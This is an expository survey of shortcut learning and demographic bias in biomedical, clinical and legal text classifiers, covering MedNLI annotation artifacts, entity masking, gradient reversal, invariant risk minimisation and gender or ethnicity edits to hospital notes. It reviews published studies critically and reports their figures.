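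Herlihy and Rudinger traced the clues to three writing habits. For each habit, the last column gives the share of matching sentence pairs that have the label in the first column.

| Label | Typical phrases | Habit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "responsive", "failed", "high risk", "possible" | Replacing a specific term with a general one, such as clindamycin with "antibiotic" | 45.2% |
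| Neutral | "smoking", "obesity", "brain injury", "joint pain" | Suggesting a likely cause, such as a drug overdose for an altered mental state | 57.8% |
| Contradiction | "normal heart rhythm", "normal blood sugars", "no history of cancer" | Declaring the patient well | 83.8% |

The classifier spotted contradictions most easily, finding 73% of them but only 54% of the entailments. The premises describe intensive-care patients, who rarely have normal findings, so a statement that a finding is normal is probably false.

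Deleting a few phrases would not solve the problem, because each one is rare. Even "smoking" appears in only 0.42% of the neutral training hypotheses, or about 16 of them. The classifier's score must come from combining many weak clues.

The researchers also used a filtering program to separate easy items from difficult ones. It repeatedly trained 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the data and set aside the items they usually got right. On the remaining difficult test items, fastText scored 0.40 without the premise, compared with 0.63 on the full test set. The method itself causes some of this drop, because the filter keeps the items that simple classifiers get wrong.

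The fastText result shows that these clues are available, not that a specialist model uses them. Even so, it makes Bio-ClinicalBERT's 82.4% on MedNLI, the baseline for the typo tests by Moradi and colleagues, weaker evidence that the model can compare two clinical sentences. A classifier could get about three-quarters of that score without reading the first sentence, the premise. A model that ignored the premise would also be undersensitive, because it would keep its label when an edit to the premise made the hypothesis true.

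### Study designs and the diseases that go with them

Ming and colleagues tested for a shortcut by changing the suspected feature directly. Their classifier, the one with errors on a cataract trial in the first section, assigns labels from a set of 61 covering study design and publication type. It is built on SPECTER2, an encoder for scientific documents, and takes as input the title, the abstract and details such as the journal and keywords. They split 166,192 biomedical articles into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

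The researchers used a program called MetaMap to find the topical terms in each test article: drugs and chemicals, diseases, body parts, genes, places and bodily processes. They then replaced 30%, 50% or all of these terms with synonyms or with different concepts of the same type. In one sentence about case-control studies, the synonym for "colorectal cancer" was "large intestine cancer" and the different concept was an advanced bladder cancer, neither of which changes the study design.

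Scores fell as the share of replaced terms rose, and fell further with different concepts than with synonyms. Replacing every term with a different concept lowered the classifier's micro-F1 from 0.668 to 0.573. (Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all labels, so common labels count for more.) For randomized trials in humans, F1 fell by 0.192.

The harshest test also deleted, inserted or swapped words at random, so topic alone does not explain the drop of 0.095. A random deletion can make a sentence hard to read and could remove a word the classifier should use, such as "randomized". The replacement terms were also sometimes clumsy. For example, the bladder cancer appeared as "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV", which is much longer than "colorectal cancer".

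### Entity masking and gradient reversal

Ming and colleagues tried two ways of weakening the shortcut during training. In the first, entity masking, they replaced every topical term in a random half of the training articles with a marker for its type, such as "disorder" or "chemical". The classifier can't learn to associate cataracts with a particular design from an article where "cataracts" has been replaced with "disorder".

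The second method, gradient reversal, changes the encoder. It adds an extra classifier that tries to predict the irrelevant attribute from the encoder's summary vector, and it trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. With θ_f for the encoder's parameters, θ_c for the label classifier's and θ_k for those of an extra classifier that predicts attribute k, the two goals are

$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_c}\Big[L_{\text{label}}-\sum_k\lambda_k L_k\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\theta_k}L_k\;\text{ for each }k$$

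L_label is the loss on the correct labels, L_k is the loss on attribute k, and λ_k sets how strongly the encoder is trained against the extra classifier. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the attribute becomes harder to predict.

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the extra classifier allows training to pursue both goals in one pass. The layer leaves the vector unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Suppose a small increase in one encoder weight lowers the label loss at a rate of 0.3 and the topic loss at a rate of 0.8. Ordinary training would increase the weight. With reversal and λ = 0.5, the combined gradient is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.1, so training decreases the weight. This removes a little information about the label from the encoder's output, but more about the topic.

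For the study-design classifier, the extra classifier predicted 53 subject headings, such as "Animals" and "Cardiovascular Diseases". The researchers left out headings from branches that describe methods, because removing those would have removed real evidence. They raised λ gradually towards 0.5. It reached 0.23 after a tenth of the maximum training time and 0.49 after half.

| Training | Micro-F1, unedited | Micro-F1, harshest test | Attack success rate |
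|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.41% |
| Entity masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.55% |
| Gradient reversal | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.31% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.94% |

Masking accounts for nearly all of the gain in robustness, although Ming and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary. Gradient reversal alone lowered the attack success rate by only 0.1 points and raised the training time from about 11 hours to 20. It did correct the error on the cataract trial, raising the probability of the right label from 0.452 to 0.696. Its overall effect was small, possibly because 53 broad headings contain little information about the individual drugs and diseases that the test replaces.

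The test also suits masking particularly well because masking hides the same types of terms that the test replaces, and the same program finds them in both cases. The benefit might be smaller in a test with a different kind of topical change.

The improved classifier also assigns more labels, which could by itself lower the attack success rate, because that measure does not penalise extra labels that are wrong. With both methods, recall on unedited articles rose from 0.658 to 0.691 and precision fell from 0.677 to 0.652. Micro-F1, which does penalise wrong labels, still improved by about 0.03 in the harshest test.

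Masking all the training articles instead of half lowered micro-F1 to 0.661 on unedited articles and 0.591 in the harshest test. Some topical terms are real evidence for a label. "A 45-year-old man" suggests a report about a single patient, and a mention of pigs helps to identify a trial in animals. With both methods in use, the classifier's probability for the correct label on one such animal trial fell from 0.559 to 0.495, just low enough that it no longer assigned the label. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the label, but both methods suppress the feature for all 61 labels at once.

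### Clues in the layout of court decisions

In law, a classifier can learn shortcuts from how a court prepares its documents. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, trained a classifier to predict from the facts of a case whether the court had found a human rights violation. They built it on Legal-BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal documents.

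The court rejected about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases as inadmissible, on formal grounds such as a missed deadline, without examining the complaint. The dataset labels these cases "no violation", and their layout differs from that of admissible cases. Their facts sections usually open with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, that information is in an earlier section, which the dataset omits. The omitted section also takes the first paragraph numbers, so the facts of an admissible case start at a higher number.

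The classifier relied heavily on the paragraph numbers. Its macro-F1, which averages F1 over the labels, was 81.2 on ordinary test cases but 51.2 after the researchers deleted the numbers from them. A new classifier trained without the numbers scored 82.7. The numbers were therefore unnecessary for a high score, but they were easier to learn than whatever the new classifier used.

The new classifier still used other shortcuts. Adding the word "represented" to the facts of a case with a violation flipped the predicted label. A simple decision tree based on single words was nearly as accurate as the BERT models, which suggests that much of the task does not require legal reasoning.

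To find more clues, Santosh and colleagues trained small decision trees to predict the outcome, collected the words the trees used, removed those words and repeated the process. An expert on the court then sorted the collected words into legally relevant and spurious ones. This method takes much less expert time than marking up whole cases, but it finds only clues that a simple model can use.

They then applied gradient reversal with three extra classifiers, which predicted the spurious words, the length of the text and the country the applicant had complained about. To check the effect, they compared the paragraphs that most influenced the main classifier with those an expert had marked as relevant. For each case, they took as many of the classifier's top paragraphs as the expert had marked and counted the matches.

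| Classifier | Paragraphs matching the expert's | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of paragraphs | 28.2% | – |
| Original | 29.7% | 81.2 |
| Without paragraph numbers | 31.5% | 82.7 |
| Without numbers, with gradient reversal | 34.5% | 81.5 |

The original classifier's choice of paragraphs was barely better than random, despite its high F1. Gradient reversal improved the match by three points and lowered F1 by about one point. It also improved the match on three related tasks, where the classifier had to identify the specific articles at issue, but never to more than 46%. These comparisons use only 50 test cases per dataset and rely on estimates of each word's influence that may be inaccurate. The study did not report how often "represented" still flipped the label after gradient reversal, which would have been a more direct test.

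Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, found signs of an even less meaningful shortcut in the same court's cases. They masked words one at a time to see which ones Legal-BERT depended on, and the most important were mainly punctuation and function words. In one case, masking a square bracket changed the prediction from no violation to violations of five articles. This example is stronger evidence than the overall pattern, because function words are common in any text, so a raw count of important words will include many of them.

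They tried to direct the model towards meaningful words by changing its attention scores. A program extracts statements such as "Bob robbed Alice" from the text and records which words belong together in a matrix A, with 1 for a linked pair and 0 for any other. If S contains the ordinary attention scores before the softmax step, the new scores are

$$S'=\alpha S+(1-\alpha)\,S\odot A$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and α is between 0 and 1. Linked pairs keep their full score, while the scores of other pairs shrink to a fraction α of their original size. On predicting which articles the court found violated, this raised micro-F1 from 72.3 to 73.8 and macro-F1 from 66.0 to 68.5.

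The claimed gain in robustness is doubtful. The paper's text says that irrelevant changes alter at least 14.40% of Legal-BERT's judgments in this task, but its results table gives between 0.17% and 0.34%, depending on the type of edit. The new attention scores lowered the highest of these rates, for masking any single word, from 0.34% to 0.25%. If the table is correct, Legal-BERT was already stable under most of these edits, and the bracket is an unusual case. The model could still rely on shortcuts, since masking one word leaves paragraph numbers, length and repeated phrases in place.

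### Drug use inferred from alcohol and smoking

Some shortcuts can harm the person described in the text. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, asked language models whether the social history in a hospital note recorded current drug use, past drug use or neither. They measured the false positive rate, the share of patients without recorded drug use whom the model labelled as current or past users. They compared this rate between notes that recorded current or past alcohol use and notes that did not.

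| Model | With alcohol use | Without alcohol use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% |
| Med42-70B, three examples | 66.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on hospital notes | 32.4% | 12.2% |

Every model in the table had a higher false positive rate when the note recorded alcohol use, and the pattern for smoking was similar. The rates also differed between male and female patients.

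Part of the effect comes from the mention of alcohol itself. Deleting these references from the notes lowered the rate for the larger Llama model, when given only instructions, from 66.2% to 55.2%. That is still almost twice the rate for notes without alcohol use, so the two sets of notes must differ in other ways that affect the model's output, such as references to smoking.

Fine-tuning on labelled hospital notes helped a great deal but did not remove the shortcut. It cut the smaller model's false positive rate by more than half in notes with alcohol use, and the gap between notes with and without alcohol use shrank from 36 points to 20. But the relative gap grew, since alcohol use doubled the false positive rate before fine-tuning and multiplied it by 2.7 afterwards. Fine-tuning mainly seems to have made the model less likely to report drug use in any note. The study doesn't report how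 often the model missed drug users, so it can't show whether the model became more accurate or only reported drug use less often.

Med42, a medical version of Llama, had a higher false positive rate than the general model with the same number of examples. The two come from different releases of Llama, so medical training may not be the cause. The samples are also small. The percentages imply that only 145 notes recorded alcohol use but no drug use. Deleting alcohol from the notes lowered the fine-tuned model's false positive rate from 32.4% to 26.9%, a difference of eight notes.

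### Training on lopsided collections

Gradient reversal needs some variety in the training data, just as pretrained models need counterexamples. Lepekhin, Sharoff and Makarov (2026), in *Adversarial Training and Contrastive Loss*, tested gradient reversal on Amazon reviews from 24 product categories. They trained a multilingual BERT to predict star ratings, with 75% of the training reviews from one category and 25% from another, and tested the model on categories that were rare or absent in training.

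Researchers compared gradient reversal with a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of some texts closer together. They paired texts with similar ratings from different categories, so the encoder has to learn what good film reviews and good game reviews have in common. Gradient reversal improved rating prediction in 15 categories, and the contrastive loss improved it in 19.

For a model trained mainly on book reviews, both methods gave a statistically significant improvement when books made up 67%, 70% or 80% of the training data, but not when they made up 90% or more. Lepekhin and colleagues suggest that the extra classifier then learns to predict "books" every time. That prediction does not depend on the encoder's vector, so the reversed gradient carries almost no information about what to remove.

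The 90% is the share of reviews that come from one category. It doesn't measure how often a feature agrees with the label, so it isn't a threshold for the disease example at the start of this section. A similar problem could still arise in a hospital's collection if nearly all its notes come from one department. The reviews were general texts, and the effect may start at a different share in specialised ones.

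### Invariant risk minimisation

Group DRO and gradient reversal both require someone to name the spurious feature. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires only that the training data come from several sources, called environments, in which the shortcut is not equally reliable. It looks for a classifier that is the best possible one in every environment at the same time. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested the usual practical version, which minimises

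$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^{e}(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^{2}\Big]$$

Φ is the classifier's output before softmax, R^e is its average loss in environment e, and w is a multiplier fixed at 1. The second term is a penalty that is large if scaling the output up or down would lower the loss in that environment.

Suppose an irrelevant word agrees with a two-way label in 70% of the texts from one hospital and 90% of those from another. A classifier trained on the pooled notes learns the average, 80%, which gives log odds of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The right values would be 0.85 for the first hospital and 2.20 for the second. The first hospital's loss would therefore fall if the output were smaller (a gradient of +0.14), and the second's would fall if it were larger (−0.14). These gradients cancel out in ordinary training, but invariant risk minimization (IRM) squares them, so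 they add up to a penalty. A real symptom that agrees with the label in 80% of the texts from each hospital has a gradient of zero in both, so it adds no penalty.

In most of the experiments, the researchers created the shortcuts themselves. They made a spurious feature in book reviews, news stories and film plots predict the label more reliably in one training environment than in the other, then reversed the relationship at test time. When the shortcut was a word inserted into the book reviews, accuracy after the reversal was 11.7% with ordinary training and 67.2% with invariant risk minimization (IRM).

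IRM did better than ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and type of shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. However, it did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on texts like those in training, where the shortcut still worked.

The loss of accuracy is harder to justify when the spurious feature has some meaning of its own. The researchers inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty made the classifier less sensitive to the names and slightly raised its overall accuracy.

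Grunenwald and colleagues kept the encoder, a small general model, frozen and trained only the final layer. A fully fine-tuned specialist model has many more parameters and might satisfy the penalty on the training texts while still relying on the shortcut. The choice of environments also matters. Earlier research that they cite found little benefit from using the genres in MultiNLI as environments, and more from environments built to differ in a known bias. Hospitals or years of court decisions would be natural environments for specialised text, but if drug use and smoking go together equally often in every hospital, IRM cannot separate that association from real evidence.

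## Demographic associations in clinical classifiers

A patient's sex, age or ethnicity can be a spurious feature for one label and real evidence for another. This makes demographic shortcuts harder to test for than the link between alcohol and drug use, because a prediction that changes with the patient's sex isn't always wrong.

### From hospital notes to a prediction

A clinical classifier can learn a demographic association in pretraining or in fine-tuning. If "man" appears near "heart disease" more often than "woman" does in the pretraining text, the model learns to give "man" a higher probability near that phrase, and its vectors reflect the association. In fine-tuning, the classifier learns from labels, which for hospital records often come from billing codes. If doctors have missed a disease more often in women, the codes contain the same error, and the classifier learns it as correct.

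*Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2020) used MIMIC-III records in which 38.0% of men and 25.8% of women had a code for narrowed heart arteries. (The paper's table reverses these two figures, but only this order matches its overall rate of 32.7%.) The difference in log odds is 0.57, so a classifier with no other information should give men higher odds than women if the codes are accurate. They may not be, because earlier research cited in the paper found that doctors under-diagnose heart disease in women.

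How much a patient's sex should affect the prediction also depends on the task. If an admission note mentions only chest pain, the patient's sex helps predict the eventual diagnosis. If a discharge summary records the diagnosis and an operation to treat it, the log odds might already be 5, and adding 0.57 would raise the probability only from 99.3% to 99.6%. For ordinary high blood pressure, the rates were 40.0% in men and 42.4% in women, so knowing the patient's sex helps little even at admission.

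### A scientific model before and after hospital notes

To see what hospital notes add, Zhang and colleagues took SciBERT, the model pretrained on scientific papers, and trained it further on MIMIC-III. They then compared the two versions on templates such as "this is a 45 yo [blank] with a pmh of diabetes", where "pmh" means past medical history. For each male or female word w that could fill the blank, they calculated

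$$\text{score}(w)=\log\frac{p(w)}{p_{\text{prior}}(w)}$$

where p(w) is the word's probability in the sentence and p_prior(w) is its probability before the model takes the condition into account. A positive score means that the condition makes the word more likely. The table shows five of the eight topics.

| Topic | SciBERT, men | SciBERT, women | After notes, men | After notes, women | Share of men among patients |
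|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.204 | 0.333 | 0.264 | −0.352 | 58.7% |
| Diabetes | 0.100 | 0.251 | 0.205 | −0.865 | 56.3% |
| HIV | 0.129 | 0.317 | 0.616 | −1.247 | 64.6% |
| Hypertension | 0.413 | 0.437 | 0.440 | −0.402 | 55.8% |
| Mental illness | −0.414 | −0.164 | 0.084 | −0.263 | 48.4% |

SciBERT's scores for men and women differed significantly on two of the eight topics, and the women's score was higher on both. After training on hospital notes, the scores differed significantly on seven topics, and the men's score was higher on all seven. Statistical significance means less here than the size of the change, because the templates (18,000 for heart disease) are variations on a few patterns.

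Training on the clinical notes clearly changed the model's gender associations, but the gender balance of the notes does not fully explain its scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned this balance from the notes, where most patients with these conditions are men. However, men made up 55.8% of patients with hypertension and about 56% of all patients in the study's largest set of records, so hypertension was not associated with gender there. Naming hypertension still multiplied the odds of a male word over a female one by about 2.3 (the exponential of 0.440 + 0.402). The scores for mental illness also shifted towards men, although most patients with mental illness were women.

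*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tests Bio-ClinicalBERT using 98 templates from real notes and eight combinations of race and gender. Of the statistically significant associations, 65.6% contradicted the pattern in MIMIC-III. The paper attributes this to amplification inside the model, but another possible source is the model's earlier pretraining on books, Wikipedia and biomedical articles.

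Some harmful associations were present before any training on hospital notes. Zhang and colleagues had SciBERT complete a sentence about where a patient who became violent was sent. The model predicted "hospital" when the sentence called the patient white or Caucasian, and "prison" when it called the patient Black or African American.

### Performance gaps and debiasing

Zhang and colleagues also used the adapted model for 57 prediction tasks, such as death in hospital, kidney failure and diabetes. They froze the encoder and trained a small network on its vectors, along with the patient's age and three scores for the severity of illness. For each task they compared recall, the share of patients with the condition whom the classifier identifies. If it finds F patients with the condition in a group and misses M, the gap between groups a and b is

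$$\frac{F_a}{F_a+M_a}-\frac{F_b}{F_b+M_b}$$

| Group | Tasks with a significant recall gap | Tasks where this group had the higher recall |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 | 8 |
| English speakers | 7 | 2 |
| White patients | 4 | 3 |
| Black patients | 5 | 1 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 |
| Asian patients | 8 | 5 |
| Medicare patients | 33 | 28 |
| Medicaid patients | 20 | 4 |

Chance alone would produce about three significant gaps in 57 tasks. It would produce more for ethnicity and insurance, where the researchers compared each group with whichever other group differed from it most. Many of the ethnicity and insurance gaps remained after a correction for multiple tests.

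A recall gap alone doesn't show that a classifier misjudges a group. If a disease is more common in one group, a classifier with a single cut-off will usually flag more of that group's members, which raises both recall and the number of false alarms. The Medicare results fit this pattern. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and on most tasks the classifiers flagged its patients more often but also wrongly flagged healthy ones more often. For Hispanic patients, the classifiers missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms, which could reflect lower disease rates, missing diagnoses in their records, or a real failure of the classifiers.

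Zhang and colleagues tried to remove gender from the model by repeating the pretraining with gradient reversal, the method Ming and colleagues used to hide an article's topic. The number of tasks with a significant recall gap between men and women fell from 13 to 9. The number with a gap in how often the classifier flagged each group stayed at 25, and the number with a gap in how often it correctly cleared healthy patients stayed at 20.

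By the end of pretraining, the extra classifier could no longer predict gender, but a new classifier trained on the finished vectors could still recover some information about gender. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra classifier was too small to compete with BERT. They also question the goal of removing gender information, since a model without it would tend to flag men and women equally often even when a disease is more common in one group.

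### Specialist models with similar accuracy

van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, edited the notes themselves. They compared BioBERT, PubMedBERT and CORe, which is BioBERT with a further phase of pretraining on patient outcomes. All three learned to predict diagnoses and death in hospital from the same admission notes. The researchers then made copies of 9,829 test notes that differed only in the patient's gender, age or ethnicity. For gender they changed the pronouns as well.

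The models were almost equally accurate. For diagnoses, the area under the ROC curve was 83.8% for PubMedBERT, 83.5% for CORe and 82.8% for BioBERT. The table shows their average predicted risk of death for the same patients.

| Model | Female | Male | Transgender | No ethnicity mentioned | White | African American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 33.5% | 33.3% | 32.6% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
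| CORe | 23.9% | 24.5% | 22.9% | 24.3% | 23.5% | 23.9% |
| BioBERT | 11.9% | 12.1% | 11.7% | 12.0% | 11.9% | 11.6% |

All three models gave transgender patients the lowest risk. van Aken and colleagues think this is because most transgender patients in the training data were young, which would make the estimate misleading for an older patient. But the data had only seven such cases, so the models may also be reacting to an unfamiliar word.

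These differences are small, at most 1.6 percentage points for gender. But averages can hide larger changes that offset each other, and the study reports no flip rates.

The models differed more in their diagnoses. PubMedBERT, the most accurate, was also the most sensitive to gender and ethnicity. It lowered the probability of most diagnoses for patients described as transgender and raised the probability of hypertension and drug abuse for African American patients. CORe and BioBERT lowered the probability of many diagnoses for African American patients, which could lead doctors to overlook a disease. One of BioBERT's largest reactions to gender was a lower probability of urinary tract disorders in men, which is medically reasonable.

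BioBERT's predicted risk of death hardly changed with age, except for the marker that MIMIC-III uses for patients over 90. Since older patients do face a higher risk, this stability is a fault (undersensitivity). CORe's predictions followed the training data closely, including many of its irregular peaks and dips. The models also gave a higher probability of a heart rhythm disorder diagnosis at age 73 than at 74, which suggests that they learned about each number separately.

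### A gender swap in the prompt

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, found much larger effects in general language models. In their main tests, they gave Llama 3.1 8B, without fine-tuning, hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patient had each of 16 diseases. The possible answers were "Yes", "No" and "Questionable". Changing the stated gender changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

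| Disease | Documents | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 531 | 53.5% |
| Heart failure | 243 | 37.9% |
| Diabetes | 572 | 35.1% |
| Asthma | 572 | 14.0% |
| Gout | 598 | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract describes the edit as a swap in the clinical notes, but according to the method section, the notes stayed the same. Each prompt contains the note followed by "The patient is a [gender]". A discharge summary usually reveals the patient's gender, so the added sentence will usually contradict the note in one of the two prompts.

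Almost all of the model's errors depended on the stated gender. For diabetes, the paper's results imply about 200 errors in 1,144 answers, and the model's answer changed with the stated gender in 201 of the 572 documents. The model therefore gave the right answer for at least one gender in nearly every document. Random variation would have made both answers wrong for the same document more often. The model may make more errors when the prompt states one gender than the other, or when the stated gender contradicts the note. The published rates don't show which explanation is correct.

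The rates also don't match how strongly each disease is linked to gender. Gout is much more common in men but had the lowest rate, while hypertension, which is about equally common in men and women, had the highest.

### Correcting answers layer by layer

Sakib and colleagues then developed a correction that needs neither retraining nor knowledge of the spurious feature. It applies the model's output step to the vector at each layer, which gives scores for "Yes" and "No" before the model has finished processing the text. The margin at layer ℓ is

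$$m_\ell=z_\ell[\text{Yes}]-z_\ell[\text{No}]$$

The method compares an early margin, m_e, with the margin at the last layer, m_l. It takes m_e from about the point where one answer first pulls clearly ahead, then computes a correction e:

$$e=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the two margins have opposite signs}\\ m_e & \text{if they agree and } |m_l|-|m_e|>\tau\\ -\max(m_e,0) & \text{if they agree but the margin has not grown by more than }\tau\end{cases}$$

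Finally, it changes the output margin from m to m + 2αe, where α sets the strength of the correction. In the main experiment, τ and α were both 0.5.

Suppose the early margin is 0.9 and the final margin is 3.0. The margin has grown by 2.1, so e is 0.9 and the output margin rises to 3.9. This strengthens the "Yes", which helps only if the model would otherwise have written a different answer. Sakib and colleagues report that this is the case for most errors of this type. If the final margin is instead 0.7, the margin has not grown, so e is −0.9. The output margin then falls to −0.2, and the answer changes from "Yes" to "No".

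The correction fixed 17.7% of the errors and made 1.3% of the correct answers wrong. Because correct answers were far more common, this amounted to roughly 400 answers fixed and 200 made wrong, which raised accuracy by about 1.2 points. Asking the model to reason step by step fixed 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong.

The share of documents whose answer depended on the stated gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. For hypertension it fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, but it rose by more than three percentage points for high triglycerides and venous insufficiency. The method fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the stated gender changed, compared with 4.9% of the other errors. Pushing every wrong answer equally hard towards the right one fixed 13.7% and 14.8% of these two groups, respectively, so the first group wasn't just easier to fix.

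When the researchers corrected the answers for every document instead of only selected answers, the share of correct "Yes" answers that became wrong rose from 0.1% to 6.4%. The method also fixed more errors than it introduced in Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. These are also general models, so the study provides no evidence about domain pretraining.

### Typos, tone and gender in patient messages

Other small edits can affect a model's answer in a similar way to gender edits, so a changed answer after a gender edit doesn't show that gender caused the change. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) compared gender edits with changes in tone and typing. They used cancer patients' questions and health questions from Reddit, and left out conditions specific to one sex. Three general language models and one medical model, Palmyra-Med, answered the original and edited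 messages. A program recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician or get a test or other resource.

The table shows the results for managing at home, in percentage points above the variation from rerunning the original message. The last column covers patients who clinicians said should not have managed at home.

| Edit | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
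|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain wording ("maybe", "I think") | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic wording ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Typos in 3% of characters | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Swapping the gender changed the advice about as often as typos did, and dramatic wording changed it more often. In a separate test with simulated conversations, diagnostic accuracy fell by 7.4 to 7.7 points after a gender swap and by 6.9 to 8.0 points when the text was in capitals. These results suggest the models are sensitive to edits in general.

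After Gourabathina and colleagues inserted extra spaces into the text, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Similar gaps appeared when they removed the patients' gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed. They used Llama-3-8B, one of the models under test, to make the gender and tone edits and to extract the advice from the models' answers, and they checked its output by hand.

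*Compared to What?* (2026) uses the same three triage questions but makes a stricter comparison, between each edit and harmless paraphrases that change a similar number of tokens. Swapping or removing gender had no significant effect beyond that of the paraphrases on any question for either model tested. This result may not hold for other tasks. In *DeVisE* (2025), demographic edits to hospital notes had statistically significant effects on predictions of death and length of stay, for which age and sex can be real evidence.

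### Whether domain pretraining is the cause

To isolate the effect of domain pretraining, researchers need to compare the labels from two models that differ only in that step. *Hurtful Words* compares such a pair in its template test, but that test measures predicted words. Its 57 prediction tasks measure labels but leave out unadapted SciBERT. CORe and BioBERT differ only in an extra pretraining phase, which made CORe's predicted risk of death depend much more on age. That phase also trained CORe to predict patient outcomes, so the medical text may not be the cause. Van Aken and colleagues did not include a general BERT for comparison, and Gourabathina and colleagues tested Palmyra-Med without the general model it came from.

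Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *CLIMB*, compared medical language models with general ones from the same families. In one test, they named a diagnosis and measured the probability that each model gave to people's names typical of eight groups, defined by sex and ethnicity. With s_g for the average probability of group g's names and μ for the mean over the groups, the disparity for one diagnosis is

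$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{g}\frac{|s_g-\mu|}{\mu}$$

Another test measured how recall changed when male patients in hospital records were changed to female. The table gives the disparity for diagnoses that either sex can have, and the change in recall, in percentage points, for records without a sex-specific diagnosis.

| General model | Medical model | Disparity, general | Disparity, medical | Change in recall, general | Change in recall, medical |
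|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | BioMistral | 0.29 | 0.32 | −3.9 | −4.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Meditron | 0.77 | 0.20 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Asclepius | 0.77 | 0.67 | −0.5 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenBioLLM | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.9 | −5.0 |

Mistral and BioMistral are the closest match, because BioMistral's developers trained the same version of Mistral further on biomedical articles and then merged the result with the original. The differences between the two are small. Meditron's much lower disparity may have another cause, since its developers started from Llama 2, while the comparison uses Llama 2's chat-tuned version.

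OpenBioLLM's recall fell by 5.0 points, but the model had found only about 5% of the diagnoses before the substitutions. Its recall dropped to almost zero whichever sex or ethnicity the researchers substituted, so the cause could be a technical fault as easily as a bias. None of the changes in recall in the full set of records was statistically significant.

Medical training also didn't make the models use sex when it was relevant to the diagnosis. Mistral and BioMistral each gave women's names the higher probability for only 13% of the diagnoses that only women can have.

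*Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) found no consistent advantage for medical or general-purpose models. For three of five types of pain, Meditron, a medical model, was less likely to recommend medication for Hispanic women than for some other groups. For one of those three, post-surgical pain, the general-purpose model GPT-4 was more likely to recommend it for Hispanic women than for some other groups. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the study compared many pairs of groups on ten patient descriptions per type of pain.

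## Specialist and general models compared under attack

Domain pretraining could make a classifier less sensitive by giving technical terms better vectors, or more sensitive by making it depend on stock phrases. Researchers can find out which only by attacking a specialist model and a general model in the same way. Moradi and Samwald tested no general model, so their results don't show whether domain pretraining raises or lowers sensitivity.

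### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two models usually differ in more than the subject of their pretraining text, and any other difference could explain why one is easier to fool. A fair comparison holds these things fixed:

- the architecture, which is the design and size of the network
- the vocabulary, since the same typo or rare synonym can split into different tokens
- the amount of pretraining
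- the labelled data and the number of passes through it in fine-tuning
- accuracy on unedited text
- the attack budget, meaning which edits the attack may make, how many, and how often it may query the classifier

BioBERT is BERT trained for a million more steps on biomedical text, so the two models also differ in their amount of pretraining, which is easy to overlook. A proper control would be BERT trained for a million more steps on general text. Gururangan and colleagues used this kind of control by adapting RoBERTa to fields unrelated to the task, but they measured only accuracy on unedited text.

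The attack success rate covers only the texts that a classifier originally got right, so a more accurate model can look less robust. Suppose a general model correctly labels 800 easy texts, and a specialist correctly labels the same 800 plus 100 harder ones. An attack flips 20% of the easy texts for both models and half of the harder ones for the specialist. The attack success rate is then 20% for the general model (160 of 800) and 23% for the specialist (210 of 900). The specialist looks worse, but it still gets 690 texts right after the attack, compared with 640 for the general model. Counting flips only on texts that both models originally got right would remove this distortion.

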